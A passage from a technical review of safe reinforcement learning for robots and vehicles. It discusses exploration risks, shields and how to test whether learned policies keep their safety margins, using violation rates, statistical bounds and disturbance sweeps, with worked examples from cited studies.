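Driving cautiously reduces the danger, but it can also prevent learning. In the braking example, the tyres can deliver any deceleration up to 4.9 m/s² on both the wet and the dry road. A car that never brakes harder than this records the same data on both, so no encoder could tell them apart. Kahn and colleagues may have seen this problem on their real quadrotor, which crashed less with the uncertainty term but ended up flying more slowly than the version without it. They suggest that it either got stuck in a poor strategy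 or overestimated its uncertainty.

A dynamics model fitted to data from one well-behaved policy can mispredict how other policies will behave. Dai and colleagues fitted a model to data from one fully trained walking policy, and it predicted steady walking for another policy that fell over immediately in the simulator. They then varied the number of policies that collected the data, keeping the total at 40,000 transitions. The retrained robot reached a normalised return of 0.15 with data from one policy, 0.42 with data from 50, and 0.90 with data from 320.

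To get this variety on the real robot, they used earlier versions of the policy and versions with moderate random noise, which were less polished but still controllable. They leave safer ways of collecting such data to future work. Han and Feng describe a related problem with recorded driving data. If the recordings contain few extreme situations, the estimate of the worst costs is inaccurate, and their cautious start depends on that estimate.

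A shield can make some experiments safe. While the car in the braking example is more than 24.4 m from the obstacle, it can brake fully for a tenth of a second to test its grip. This slows it by 0.88 m/s on the dry road and 0.49 m/s on the wet one. If the measured loss of speed can be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the estimated friction coefficient can be wrong by about 0.1. After a reading of 0.88 m/s, the shield should therefore use a coefficient of 0.8, which reduces the assumed stopping distance from 22.9 m to 14.3 m.

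The test measures only the surface under the car at that moment. If there is ice closer to the obstacle, the shield will take over too late. Han and Feng's method has the same weakness, because it assumes the dynamics stay fixed during deployment. They suggest adding a detector for sudden changes, such as a move from dry pavement to ice, but haven't built one.

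## How to test whether a policy keeps its margin

Before putting a policy on a road, an engineer needs evidence that it keeps its margin, whatever method produced it. Papers often show a rising return and a trajectory that clears the obstacle, but both are weak evidence.

A policy can even get a higher return by colliding with the obstacle. Chriat and Sun's reward is negative at every step, so a collision that ends the episode also stops the penalties. In the earlier example, the first-order car crosses from one side of the obstacle to the other at 2 m/s, with d = s = 1, ten steps per second and no discounting. The shortest path around the obstacle has a return of about −15,200, and driving straight through has a return of −13,400. If the simulator ends the episode at the moment of collision, the return is −8,800.

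*Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) compared policies on the cart-pole, a standard test problem in which a policy balances a pole on a moving cart. Under strong lasting pushes, a policy trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a relative of DDPG with random actions, scored higher than the others because it failed sooner.

Comparing returns doesn't show which policy is safe either. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, compared SAC with and without a safety filter on the cart-pole. The filtered version never broke the constraints, and its return matched or exceeded the unfiltered version's.

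A single clean trajectory, as in the car experiment, is also compatible with a high violation rate.

### What to report

*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, asks for at least task success, constraint violations, their severity, efficiency, and the variation between random seeds or repeated runs. For the car, a useful report would contain:

- **The violation rate**, with the per-step rate given separately. If 100 drives of 50 steps contain 50 unsafe steps, the per-step rate is 1%, but the violation rate is 1% if they all fall in one drive and 50% if they fall in 50 different drives.
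- **The smallest h in each run.** Drives that pass at 1 cm and at 1 m both count as clean, but only one of them had room for a stronger gust. For a car with momentum, the stopping distance has to come off this figure.
- **The depth of each violation**, meaning how far h fell below zero.
- **Task success.** A car that never leaves its starting point has a violation rate of zero.
- **The noise in training and in testing**, including its strength, how long each disturbance lasts and where it enters. Gu and colleagues warn that the choice of disturbance parameters can significantly change how an algorithm appears to perform.

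A test of a filtered policy should also report how often the filter intervened and how often it found no permissible action. When Kushwaha and Biron's filter finds no such action, it relaxes its constraint at a penalty, and they don't treat the relaxed constraint as a guarantee. The filter worked well on the cart-pole, but on simulated running robots it often had to relax the constraint and reduced violations only in some settings.

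### How many clean runs are enough

If a policy's true violation rate is p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean runs, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. For small n the exact solution is lower:

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the rate | Example |
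|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | a single published trajectory |
| 3 | 63% | one setting of the automated truck |
| 5 | 45% | the two-legged robot on oiled ground |
| 25 | 11% | one disturbance level in Glossop's tests |
| 200 | 1.5% | the point robot among four obstacles |
| 300 | 1.0% | |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | |

One violation raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so claiming a violation rate under 1% then takes about 475 runs. This method needs no model of the noise, unlike the theoretical bounds on leaving the safe set.

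The test needs independent runs. Violations cluster, so 300 steps of one drive don't count as 300 runs. Even 300 independent runs of one trained policy test only that policy, and they won't show whether the training method produces a bad policy, say, one time in five.

The tester must also not keep testing policies until one passes, because a policy with a true violation rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 clean runs. On average, one in 20 such policies would pass.

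The limit holds only for the conditions the test sampled. The braking policy trained on the dry road can complete 300 clean runs there, but if one drive in twenty is on a wet road, where the policy always fails, the violation rate in use is at least 5% and could be almost 6%.

Such a mismatch can be harder to spot with gusts. If the test draws a new gust at every step, the 0.41 m margin keeps unsafe steps to about 0.02%. If real gusts are no stronger but last about a second, 12% of steps are unsafe with the same margin.

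### Statistical verification before deployment

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (August 2026), Curcio, Cao and Caccamo build this kind of test into training. They define the operating conditions as a region of starting states and a random process that generates disturbances. Each run draws a starting state uniformly from the region and a disturbance sequence from the process, and lasts a fixed number of steps.

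An *evolution strategy* trains the policy by making random changes to the network's weights, scoring the altered policies on whole runs, and moving the weights toward the changes that scored better. The verifier then draws new runs. If a run breaks a constraint or falls below a promised minimum return, the algorithm adds it to the training set, resumes training, and restarts verification from zero. Once a policy passes, the algorithm enlarges the region along one axis and repeats the process.

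A pass means, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of runs under these conditions break a constraint or miss the promised return. Curcio and colleagues don't state the number of runs. A fixed-size test would need 459 runs with no failures to establish the same limit at the same confidence.

They applied the method to a cart-pole and a quadrotor and compared it with four versions of SAC. The original regions come from a linear controller with a mathematical safety certificate, and the enlarged ones are those that the new method reached:

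| Violation rate | Cart-pole, original region | Cart-pole, enlarged | Quadrotor, original region | Quadrotor, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified policies | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC | 13.7% | 20.2% | 8.6% | 18.7% |
| SAC with a stability reward | 2.6% | 7.2% | 5.3% | 15.0% |
| SAC with a multiplier | 2.6% | 7.1% | 47.6% | 54.1% |
| SAC correcting the linear controller | 5.0% | 8.4% | 14.6% | 40.7% |

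The SAC versions all converged to similar returns on each task, but their violation rates on the quadrotor's original region ranged from 5% to 48%. The comparison favours the verified policies, which were trained on their own failures until the verifier found no more.

The enlarged regions have 6.14 times the original volume for the cart-pole and 224 times for the quadrotor. Both regions grew by about 57% per dimension on average. The quadrotor's ratio is much larger because its state has twelve dimensions, while the cart-pole's has four.

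Repeated verification weakens the guarantee. On each attempt, a policy with a violation rate above 1% has up to a 1% chance of passing by luck. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one false pass could reach 18%. Testing the final policy once more on new runs, with no retraining afterwards, would fix this.

The quadrotor experiments also show that a verified policy can fail under other conditions. Policies from the first stage of training had passed verification on the small original region. Curcio and colleagues then flew them through a series of waypoints in a more detailed simulator, and neither the policy trained with noise nor the one trained without it completed the course. The different dynamics may have caused the failures, or the waypoints may have taken the quadrotor outside its verified region.

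The final policies worked on a real cart-pole and quadrotor, even in wind from a powerful fan that made the linear controller fail on the quadrotor. The sampled disturbances did not include this wind, so the 1% guarantee doesn't cover these flights. The team also measured tracking errors and completion times instead of violation rates. The version trained with small errors in its measurements and actions flew more smoothly and followed the course more closely.

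### Raising the disturbance until the policy fails

A *disturbance sweep* tests how close a policy is to failing, which a pass at one noise level can't show. The tester keeps the policy fixed, raises one disturbance in steps and repeats the runs at every level.

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides open-source simulators for such tests, with a cart-pole and a quadrotor restricted to one or two dimensions. Users can add noise, a lasting offset or a brief impulse to the actions or measurements, apply outside forces, and vary masses and lengths. The software records every constraint violation.

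One set of cart-pole tests varied the pole's length and the noise on the input. A policy trained against an adversary that disturbed its inputs tolerated input noise well but coped less well with changes in pole length. Training with random pole lengths improved tolerance to those changes. Controllers that used even an inexact model of the cart-pole seemed less sensitive to pole length than the learned policies. Varying a single condition therefore can't show that a policy is robust in general.

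Glossop used the same software for longer sweeps, with 25 runs of up to 250 steps at each level. The reward fell gradually as random noise on the outside forces increased, but under a lasting push it dropped suddenly when the policy could no longer keep the pole up. The best policy, trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), withstood a lasting error of about 5 N in the commanded force, considerably more than the others. It would have passed a test at 4 N, but that test would not have shown how close it was to its limit.

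Glossop also trained policies at several noise levels and tested each at several levels. Training without noise usually gave the best reward, even in noisy tests. Training with noise in the outside forces helped slightly when the test noise was strong, and another million training steps didn't improve the result.

The task explains much of this result, which seems to contradict the idea that a nominal policy lacks a margin. The best place for the cart is the middle of the track with the pole upright, well away from failure, so the reward encourages the policy to keep a margin. The reward doesn't do this for a car that has to pass an obstacle. Glossop also measured reward rather than constraint violations, so the result is weak evidence about safety.

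Ju, Peters and Arenz tested a simulated four-legged robot in a sweep from October 2026 (*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*). Their *safety critic* predicts whether the robot will stay upright over a number of future steps, and a filter adjusts actions that lower the prediction. They compared this method with plain PPO and with PPO plus a learned barrier filter, using five random seeds.

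Ju and colleagues ran two sweeps that varied how often a disturbance occurred on flat and uneven ground. One added action noise with a standard deviation of half the action range, and the other doubled the strength of the pushes. Plain PPO failed quickly under action noise, although it had trained with randomised dynamics. The barrier filter helped, and the new method had the highest success rates overall. The paper plots these rates as curves and doesn't give the numbers.

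A prediction horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, and with one step it reacted too late.

The action noise and the push test different things. Ju and colleagues describe the noise as a stand-in for a poor policy, so it probably enters before the filter, which can then correct it. A push acts on the robot directly, as a gust of wind would.

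The critic predicted falls about 30 steps ahead on flat ground and 25 on uneven ground. It classed 8.0% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground and 17.6% on uneven ground. These figures may be unreliable, because the reported accuracy on flat ground is only 62%, which doesn't fit error rates of 8% and 7%.

### A parking robot that tolerates noise

In the master's thesis *Reinforcement Learning Control for Mobile Robot Parking with Safety Constraints* (City College of New York), Wu (2025) reports that learned policies tolerate noise. Wu used DDPG to train policies to park a simulated robot car from random starts around the target. In the simplest model, the policy sets the car's speed and turning rate directly. A more realistic model includes mass and inertia, and the policy sets the wheel forces. A third model adds random noise to those forces.

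With the noise, the cars still reached the target, but their paths were rougher and their speeds oscillated more. Wu concludes that the controller is robust to such disturbances. However, the thesis contains a separate training curve for the noisy model, so the policy had probably trained with the same noise. These runs also had no obstacle, and the results are example trajectories without violation rates.

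Wu studied obstacles in other experiments, with no reported noise. In one, the reward included a penalty near the obstacle:

−10/(1 + 5(d − r − Δr)²),

where d is the distance to the obstacle's centre, r its radius and Δr a safety margin. Most drives avoided the obstacle, but some entered the safety margin. The formula may be part of the reason. The penalty is largest at the edge of the margin, at 10 points, and falls off on both sides. A car 1 m inside the edge loses 1.7 points, the same as a car 1 m outside it.

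Wu then added a barrier filter to the simplest model. Steering has no immediate effect on h in that model, so the filter can change only the forward speed. A policy trained without the filter moved erratically near the obstacle and never reached the goal. After retraining with the filter, the policy drove the car smoothly around the obstacle from several starting points. The reward had no obstacle term, so the policy must have learned the detour from how the filter limited the car's speed.

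The noise test had no obstacle and the obstacle tests had no reported noise, so the thesis leaves open whether the car would keep its margin in noise. The studies differ widely in how far their tests departed from training:

| Study | Conditions in training | Conditions in the test | New dynamics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curcio and colleagues, simulation | sampled starts and disturbances | new draws from the same conditions | no |
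| Curcio and colleagues, hardware | the same simulation | real machines, with and without a fan | yes |
| Yuan and colleagues | fixed or random pole length, or an adversary | changed pole lengths and input noise | yes, for some policies |
| Glossop, main sweeps | no added noise, or an adversary | noise, lasting pushes and impulses | yes |
| Ju and colleagues | flat ground, randomised dynamics | uneven ground, pushes twice as strong | yes |
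| Wu, noisy parking | noisy wheel forces | noisy wheel forces | apparently not |

### Separating the policy from the filter

If an adapted policy with a safety filter steers the car past the obstacle in noise without a violation, the policy may have learned to keep its distance, or the filter may be holding the car away. The filter's learned part may also be equivalent to a fixed buffer that a designer could have set by hand. Chriat and Sun report no violation rates and don't rule out any of these possibilities.

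Four set-ups would separate them:

| Set-up | Policy | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| A | adapted | its own learned filter |
| B | adapted | none |
| C | adapted | ordinary filter with a fixed margin |
| D | nominal | ordinary filter with the same fixed margin |

For a fair comparison, the tester first runs A and C without noise and sets the fixed margin so that both keep the same average clearance. The tester then runs all four set-ups with the same recorded gusts. About 300 runs per set-up give a good chance of distinguishing a 1% violation rate from a 5% one.

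If B stays clear of the obstacle, the policy itself has learned to keep a margin. If only B fails, the safety comes from the filter. If C matches A, the learned part of the filter does no more than a fixed buffer would, as the algebra of Chriat and Sun's barrier condition suggests for their car. If D also matches A and takes no longer to reach the goal, the adapted training had no measurable benefit.

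The tester should then repeat all four with stronger gusts. With a fixed margin of 0.41 m in the running example, doubling the gusts from 0.5 to 1 m/s raises the share of unsafe steps from 0.02% to 3.7%. A controller that adjusts its margin while driving should stay well below 3.7%, but one that learned a constant margin in training should do no better than the fixed margin.
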